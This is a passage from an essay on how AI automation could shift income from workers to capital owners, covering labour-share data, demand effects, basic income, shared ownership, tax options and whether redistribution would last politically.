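If the central bank does not change the real interest rate, workers spend less, firms expect weak sales and invest less than they otherwise would, and output falls by 7 percent. Automating saves each firm money, but when all firms automate, they lose customers. If the bank maintains full employment, the same technology eventually makes workers about 4.5 percent better off than before.

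Managing this could be difficult. For firms to keep hiring, wages have to fall relative to prices, so at first prices rise and workers spend less, even with full employment. Later, weak spending by workers could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks have trouble cutting rates that far. Fornaro and Wolf say they aren't predicting a slump.

The investment firm Citadel, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), says a lasting fall in demand would require several things at once, including near-total replacement of labour, almost no new investment to absorb the savings and no response from governments. This is a reasonable description of what a permanent collapse would take. But Fornaro and Wolf's example requires only a three-point shift in income and a passive central bank, so a recession along the way is much easier to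 imagine.

The other problem is a lasting change in who does the buying, which neither a central bank nor an investment boom can fix. Firms don't need workers as customers if someone else will buy from them. If $1 billion moves from wages to the owners of data centres and they spend it on chips, total spending stays the same, but it shifts from supermarkets and hairdressers to chip makers. Firms then adapt by making more of what the owners want.

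Something like this was already happening in 2026, although lost wages weren't the cause. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, had reached a rate of $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Data centres were keeping construction and manufacturing busy while housing struggled. An economy can clearly sell enormous quantities of goods that households don't use.

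A sudden loss of wages could hurt companies too, because workers buy their products. But this need not force companies to share the gains, since an economy that sells mainly to wealthy owners and other companies could keep growing for a long time.

### What had happened to labour's share by late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The figure excludes farming and government, so it isn't comparable with the 60 percent that economists often use for the whole economy.

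Labour's share had been falling for decades before companies used much AI. GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions, manufacturers moving work abroad and, more recently, automation, and mentions AI only as a possibility. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind companies' record profit margins also largely predate the AI boom. He credits ordinary automation, slower hiring and investment in equipment. But he doesn't think the decline in labour's share has to stop at 50 percent.

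Judging by the starting figures Korinek and colleagues use, AI probably can't yet explain much of the shift in income from labour to capital. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and that firms used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. Even if AI had replaced a worker in every case, that would have shifted only about 0.8 percent of national income.

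The size of the long decline in labour's share also depends on how economists measure it. Part of what a company earns goes to replacing worn-out equipment and doesn't make its owners richer. The Cato Institute excludes both this depreciation and taxes, and finds that labour's share of American income was 70 percent in the second quarter of 2023, close to its long-run average of 69 percent. In the podcast *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Imas and Trammell, one speaker cites research that finds no decline when the accounting rules are kept the same over time.

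AI could still have a large effect later, but a record low in 2026 is weak evidence that it has already started moving income from workers to owners. Figures for a single quarter need particular caution. In August the bureau put the second-quarter share at 52.9 percent, but it later reported 53.0 percent for the third quarter as a record low, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards in between.

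### Who owns the capital

A worker who loses $10,000 in wages loses nothing overall if they gain $10,000 from shares, but few people own enough shares for this. Fornaro and Wolf note that the richest tenth of Americans own most of the country's capital. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58 percent of families owned some shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, and the typical holding among those families was about $52,000.

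In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total capital income is 81 percent higher than without AI, but much of the increase comes from new machines and goes to whoever pays for them. The yearly return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, which adds about $940 a year on $52,000. An accountant with $52,000 in capital who keeps a job but earns $53,100 instead of $60,000 would still be about $6,000 a year worse off. Share prices might also jump, which the model doesn't cover, but a family with $5 million in shares would gain about a hundred times as much as one with $52,000.

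Ownership could also become more concentrated. Today, somebody who saves a lot slightly lowers the return on everyone's savings, because more equipment is of limited use without more workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell compares this to giving a third hammer to a person with two hands. If robots can do the workers' jobs, extra capital keeps earning a good return, and families that save more can pull further ahead indefinitely. At a steady return of 5 percent, a family that reinvests four-fifths of its income from capital would have about seven times its starting wealth after fifty years. A family that reinvests a fifth would have 1.6 times as much, and one that started with nothing and couldn't save from wages would still have nothing.

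Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share falls to zero only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfectly interchangeable with people, or capital must keep growing faster than labour without its return ever falling too low to make saving worthwhile. This is a strong objection to forecasts for an economy that still needs electricians and nurses, but a much weaker one to a forecast for full automation, which assumes that machines can do everything those workers do. Wealth could still become very concentrated well before full automation. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose nearly a third of their pay while most of the economy's work still needs people, and those who have to sell their shares to get by would own even less when the robots arrived.

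## Institutions that could spread the gains, and whether they would last

About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice much faster than farm labourers' pay, so landless labourers could no longer afford to eat. Barbers went hungry too, because people short of money put off haircuts.

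Sen explains this with the idea of entitlements, the goods a person can lawfully get by using what they own or can do. A farmer can eat the rice he grows, but a labourer has to exchange work for wages and wages for rice. If either exchange goes badly, the labourer can starve, however much rice is in the shops. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, when it had more food per person than in any other year from 1971 to 1976. Floods had left many farm labourers without work.

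Someone who has to work 101 hours to buy a good costing $10.10 is in the labourer's position. The comparison holds for Sen's main point, that high output doesn't feed people who have no claim on it. But food became more expensive in Bengal, while AI would make many goods cheaper, which would help anyone with even a small income from a source other than work. Rich countries also already pay pensions and benefits to many millions of people, which colonial Bengal did not. However, famines end, and if AI made labour permanently worthless, people would need a permanent new claim on output.

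Indian governments have often prevented famine by hiring people for public works, such as digging ditches, so that those people had wages to buy food. After full automation, machines could do this work for less, and the wage would in effect be a cash transfer that people had to work for. The same would be true of many jobs that the law reserves for people.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay from the DeepMind Institute, compares eleven policies for this situation on welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. These aims can conflict. A government could start monthly payments quickly and keep everyone fed, but the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the budget. Giving people shares in companies would make them owners, but it would take much longer.

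### Sending people money

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount with no conditions. If every American, including children, received $12,000 a year at today's prices, the payments would equal about 13% of American output, which is roughly $90,000 per person.

| | Output per person | Labour share | Tax needed on all income | Tax needed if only capital income pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
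| Today | $90,000 | 60% | 13.3% | 33% |
| Free cognitive work, using Barak's 43 percent gain | $129,000 | 45% (assumed) | 9.3% | 17% |
| Ten times today's output | $900,000 | Near zero | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These taxes come on top of the ones that already fund schools, defence and other government spending, but much of the money returns to the people who paid it. With a flat tax of 13.3 percent, someone with an income of $90,000 would pay $12,000 and get $12,000 back. Alex Tabarrok's estimates of the redistribution needed are lower, at most about 5 percent of GDP, because they cover only what workers as a group would lose.

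The last row, where a basic income looks almost free, assumes a tenfold rise in output, which would probably require machines that do physical work too. It also assumes that the payment stays at $12,000 while average income rises to $900,000. The payment might still meet people's needs if food, care and housing became cheaper, but not if richer people bid up rents.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses linking the payment to total output or capital so that it grows with the economy. In the last row, everyone would then receive $120,000, and the tax would stay at 13.3 percent. By the paper's measure, a basic income reduces inequality only through the tax that funds it, because an equal payment leaves the dollar gaps between incomes unchanged. For meeting needs, though, how much a household has matters more than the gaps.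 A household whose income rises from $6,000 to $18,000 can buy three times as much, even if its neighbour also gets $12,000.

A negative income tax pays more to people who earn less. If someone with no earnings gets $12,000 and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and the payment stops at earnings of $24,000. This requires much less tax than a basic income while most people have jobs, but recipients keep only half of each extra dollar they earn. If wages disappeared, everyone without capital would get the full amount, as they would under a basic income.

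This flexibility is a good reason to introduce one before anyone knows how far automation will go. A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends it as the centre of a "least regret" strategy, together with targeted industrial policy. The recommendation came from an automated multi-agent evaluation of twenty-four policies, which is no substitute for evidence from countries that have tried them.

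Wage insurance gives money to people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* describes an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for a limited time. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner than similar workers and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. This evidence is unusually strong, and wage insurance would help an accountant become an electrician, but it would do little once there were no decent jobs left.

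### What a cash trial can show

Growiec and colleagues say that basic income experiments generally find small effects on work and improvements in well-being, though no country has introduced a permanent basic income. These experiments address the common worry that people would stop working if they received money for nothing. In a trial partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, 1,000 adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment led recipients to work between one and two hours less a week.

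A reduction of an hour or two in working time is reassuring for a country that still needs workers, but working less would hardly matter if machines could do the work instead.

The trial also can't show what happens when a whole economy stops needing labour, because almost nothing outside the recipients' lives changed. A thousand people are too few to move rents or wages in two states. The recipients could still find work and knew they would need it when the money ended. Outside funders paid for the trial, so it didn't test whether a government could keep collecting the tax or whether voters would keep supporting it.

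A Kenyan study avoided one of these problems by paying enough people to change the local economy. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households, and Dennis Egger and colleagues found that local economic activity rose by about $2.50 for every dollar given, with hardly any inflation. But the money came from donors abroad, just as the townspeople's haircuts and lessons depended on $100 a week from outside. The study doesn't show where such money would come from if the donors had lost their wages too.

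### Providing services instead

Trammell and Ho compare basic income with state-provided services, shared ownership of capital, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a country. They leave aside how the state raises the money.

Taxpayers fund both public services and cash payments, but people receive services according to need. Someone with a basic income of $12,000 can't pay for a $60,000 operation, while a public hospital can treat that person without giving $60,000 to everyone who is healthy. Services also protect people from rising prices. If 100 families compete for 90 flats and each receives another $500 a month, rents may rise by most of that amount and ten families will still have nowhere to live. Ten more flats would house them, if the city allowed the construction.

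Public services can be expensive while people do most of the work, because hospitals, for example, have to compete for scarce nurses. With full automation, care and teaching could become very cheap to provide, so public services would be easier to fund with a labour share near zero than they are now. Their effect on investment depends mainly on the taxes that pay for them, although a public builder or hospital might also discourage private ones. Public services also give families less choice than cash would, because a family has to accept the school or flat that the state offers instead of spending the money on whatever it thinks it needs.

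### Making everyone an owner

Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets and pays them the returns. Autor and Thompson prefer it to a basic income because recipients become owners whose income doesn't depend on politicians renewing a transfer each year. It would be useful even without full automation, since people whose wages fell would have some capital income to help offset the loss.

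Giving every American a meaningful stake would be expensive. At a 5 percent return, an income of $12,000 a year requires $240,000 of capital. For 342 million Americans, that comes to about $82 trillion, or nearly half of all American household wealth. If the economy and its wealth were ten times larger, the same sum would be less than 5 percent of household wealth.

Taxpayers pay if the government buys the shares, and existing shareholders pay if companies have to give them away. Suppose companies must issue new shares equal to 1 percent of their stock to a public fund each year. After twenty years the fund would own about 18 percent of each company (1 − 1/1.01²⁰). Private investors who would have earned 8 percent a year would earn only about 6.9 percent, because the new shares would dilute theirs. This is much the same as a 13 percent tax on their capital income, and would discourage investment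 about as much. A single transfer would discourage it less if nobody expected another.

According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood suggest in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that shares in AI companies be spread widely before the gains arrive. This would insure people against uncertainty about AI's path and might avoid very high taxes on capital later. But it has to start early, since giving shares only to young people and newborns would take decades to spread ownership widely, by Autor and Thompson's estimate.

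For the gains to stay spread, people also have to keep their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and much of the country's industry soon belonged to a small group. Growiec and colleagues therefore say nobody should be able to sell their basic capital or accumulate other people's. Autor and Thompson would also give the owners a say in how companies are run, because dividends alone leave control with a few large shareholders.

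A sovereign wealth fund makes it harder for individuals to sell their stake, but easier for politicians to take the income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor faced a large budget deficit and cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, even though the fund still had the money. Shared ownership probably makes people's claim to the gains more durable, but the amount they receive still depends on whoever sets the payout.

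### What to tax when wages disappear

All of these policies need a source of revenue that doesn't shrink along with wages. Korinek and Lockwood warn that AI could erode both main sources, taxes on labour and taxes on consumption.

| Tax on | Who pays | Effect on investment | When the labour share is near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Mostly workers | Little direct effect | Raises almost nothing |
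| Consumption | Anyone who buys things, including people living on benefits | Little, if the rate stays the same | Works while people still use most of the output |
| Capital income | Owners of companies, buildings and machines | Lowers the return and may drive capital abroad | Works, because nearly all income comes from capital |
| Chips and robots | Their owners, and partly their customers | Slows production of what the economy may need most | Works while chips and robots are scarce |
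| AI use, or tokens | AI companies and their customers | Discourages both the use and development of AI | Raises less and less if AI software becomes very cheap |
| Land | Landowners | Almost none, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land | Works, but land may bring in too little income |

A consumption tax need not discourage investment, because investors pay it only when they spend the money. With a tax of 25 percent, $125 buys $100 worth of goods today. If the owner invests the $125 and earns 10 percent, the $137.50 buys $110 worth next year, so the return in goods is still 10 percent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see consumption taxes as a main source of revenue while AI is replacing workers.

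A tax on household spending takes a larger share of a poor household's income, because poor households spend a larger share of what they have. Paying the revenue out equally can reverse that. If one household spends $20,000 and another $180,000, a 10 percent tax takes $2,000 from the first and $18,000 from the second. Each gets $10,000 back, so the poorer household gains $8,000. But if AI systems came to use most of the economy's output to build more machines, household spending would be a small part of the economy, and the state would have to tax capital directly.

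Taxing capital income is harder for a country acting alone, because owners can invest abroad. If an investment earns 8 percent and the tax is 40 percent, the owner keeps 4.8 percent and would do better with a foreign investment that pays 6 percent after tax. Cooperation between countries would help, although each would be tempted to undercut the others' tax rates. A country can more easily tax its land, because owners can't move it abroad.

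Land and natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. Taxing away all of that income would raise less than $4,500 per American, too little for a $12,000 basic income. If output grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, land and natural resources would bring in up to $45,000 per person, and a tax of about 27 percent on that income could pay for the basic income. Assessors would still have to separate the value of a plot from that of the buildings on it.

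Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI software to become useless while a tax on hardware keeps working. In their model, production needs both hardware (physical capital, including chips and robots) and the thinking that directs it, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, it becomes plentiful because software is easy to copy, and the supply of hardware limits output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal initial shares, a tenfold rise in thinking relative to hardware would raise hardware's share of income from 50 to 91 percent, and a hundredfold rise would raise it to 99 percent.

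Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) are more optimistic about taxing software. In *Token Taxes*, they propose a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. The surcharge could raise useful revenue during the transition, and Growiec and colleagues agree that it might at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax. But if people used ten times as many tokens and each cost a tenth as much, a 10 percent surcharge would raise no more than before, however much the AI produced.

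The case for taxing hardware also depends on chips staying scarce, since in Song's model the rent on them can otherwise fall almost to zero. A tax on all capital income is therefore safer than one on chips, because the government doesn't have to guess which kind of capital will earn the income. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers public ownership of capital as well as taxes on it.

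The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the number of chips and robots. Companies would bid for permits to build them, and the state would pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat this as roughly equivalent to a capital tax that funds a basic income, but harder to evade because companies have to pay before they build. A tight limit would also slow growth.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a different case for taxing automation. Suppose a firm gains $10,000 a year by replacing a worker, but other firms lose $12,000 in profit because the worker stops buying from them. A 30 percent tax on profits wouldn't change the firm's decision, since it would still gain $7,000. A basic income wouldn't either, because it is paid whether or not the firm automates. A $12,000 tax on replacing the worker would stop this firm from automating, while a firm that stood to gain $40,000 would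 still go ahead. In the paper's model, retraining workers and giving them company shares solve only part of the problem.

A policy that supports people after they lose their jobs may therefore do nothing to prevent too many job losses. But Fornaro and Wolf's results suggest that a central bank could avoid much of the fall in sales by keeping the economy at full employment. The tax would also require officials to decide what counts as replacing a worker, and it would raise no money once firms had no workers left to replace.

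### Why the payments might not last

Even a government that solved the tax problem could later stop paying people. The writer Rudolf Laine argues that capital becomes more powerful when AI can replace labour, because people with money no longer need to persuade others to work for them. Today talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to sell their skills. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money for it, but SpaceX pulled well ahead. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone with enough computers could run thousands of copies of it.

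Laine extends the argument to governments. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have had practical reasons to educate their people and allow them a good deal of freedom, because skilled and prosperous citizens made the state richer and stronger. Citizens could also strike, and soldiers could refuse to fire on them. If AI ran the economy and the army, a government could ignore a strike. Laine thinks governments might well pay a basic income, so he worries less about hunger than about people having no way to insist on the payment and little chance of rising through their own work.

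*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with countries that live on oil or minerals. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes and skills less, so it has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. AI could give governments and companies a similar source of income almost anywhere.

Oil states have a mixed record. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Qatar's citizens live well, but they can't vote out their ruler, and migrant workers don't get the citizens' pensions. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a lot. That is encouraging for established democracies, but Laine notes that only about 13 percent of people live in liberal democracies. The comparison may also be too optimistic, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, and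 a state with advanced AI might not.

Autor and Thompson think democracy could be at risk, because its legitimacy rests partly on a belief that voters contribute to the economy as well as benefit from it. In the United States, working-age adults without jobs already face punitive rules and little respect from legislators, while workers can make claims as contributors. If most citizens were seen as claimants, they fear, democracy might not survive for long. They add that a crisis could come well before AI made all labour obsolete, if labour's share of income fell steeply within a decade or two.

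### Reasons to expect them to last

Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep a claim on public money without having any labour to withhold. Tens of millions of people receive a state pension without working, and politicians are usually afraid to cut it. But pensioners paid in while they worked, and younger voters expect to become pensioners themselves, so they are weaker evidence about people who have never worked. Their example also suggests giving everyone a personal account from birth, so that the claim feels like property and rich and poor alike would lose something if a government cut it.

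Voters could also act before they lose their leverage. If AI takes over cognitive work first, a country will still need its electricians, nurses and soldiers for some years. These workers could insist on a settlement that shares the gains with everyone, though electricians whose pay had just risen might not strike to help accountants who had lost their jobs. The settlement would probably last longer if it were written into the constitution or gave people shares of their own. A parliament can cut a benefit in an ordinary budget, but it usually needs a larger majority to change a constitution, and courts may stop it from taking people's shares.

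The economists' letter of July 2026 shows that concern is widespread. ABC News reports that its signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They called for new "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". The letter is evidence that they agree governments should act, but it was only four sentences long and gave little detail about what governments should do.

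*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* casts doubt on redistribution plans from AI companies. It argues that the people affected usually have to force the powerful to accept a social contract, and that the public hasn't yet decided what it wants. Voters may act late, because most software engineers still had jobs in 2026 and people rarely organise against a loss they haven't suffered. If engineers organise only after many of them have lost their jobs, their strikes might have less effect.

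A third reply is that a very rich society could support everyone with a very small share of its income. At ten times today's output, the $12,000 payment would take 1.3 percent of income. Laine considers a more extreme case, in which the richest Americans give away 1 percent of their wealth after it has doubled 16 times, or grown about 65,000-fold. That would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

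The low cost of a basic income also weakens the argument that competition between countries would force governments to abandon their people. If a country could grow by 30 percent a year by reinvesting all its output, it would still grow by about 29.6 percent if it spent 1.3 percent of that output on a basic income. After fifty years, its economy would be about 14 percent smaller than that of a rival that spent nothing on its people, a disadvantage too small to justify letting anyone starve.

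However, people may not help others even when helping is cheap. Rich countries give less than half of the United Nations' 1970 foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Their voters mostly support pensions for fellow voters but are less generous to people abroad, who can't vote in their elections. Even a basic income that costs almost nothing is therefore most likely to last where its recipients keep real political power.

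### Countries that own little AI

Most countries would have to buy AI from companies based elsewhere. Suppose a country produces 100 and pays its workers 60, then uses foreign AI to do half their work. If competing suppliers charge 3 for the AI, the country saves 27 and can use some of it to support the workers who lost their jobs. If a single supplier charges 29, almost all the lost wages go abroad. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country might even fall, because the people with the largest incomes would live elsewhere.

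Poor countries could also lose a way of earning money from rich ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, thinks growth based on call centres and back-office work for foreign companies is finished, though he doubts that many countries could have copied India's success with it. He expects machines such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots to become the new source of growth. These could raise output even where engineers are scarce, but a country has to pay for them with exports or loans. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that high public debt leaves many governments with little to spend on expensive AI projects. He recommends improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use existing AI.

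If the machines arrived and the income from them stayed in the country, even a poor state could afford a small payment to everyone. In a country with output of $2,000 per person, paying everyone $1,100 a year, or about $3 a day, would take 55 percent of output. If output rose tenfold, the same payment would take 5.5 percent.

Keeping the income in the country is the hard part. A tax on AI at the point of sale, like the one Irwin and colleagues propose, could let the buyer's government collect some of it, but a supplier that the country can't do without could raise its prices or threaten to leave. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that countries without frontier AI would remain customers with little economic leverage. He wants middle powers to build their own models together for around $500 billion over four years,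 which a group of fairly rich countries could afford but the poorest could not.

Autor and Thompson concede that the policies they recommend for rich countries would not help most of the world's workers. Someone in a country that owns no AI and can't tax it would depend on foreign voters or companies to share what they have. A global basic income would solve this in theory, but no institution has the power to collect the taxes to fund it.
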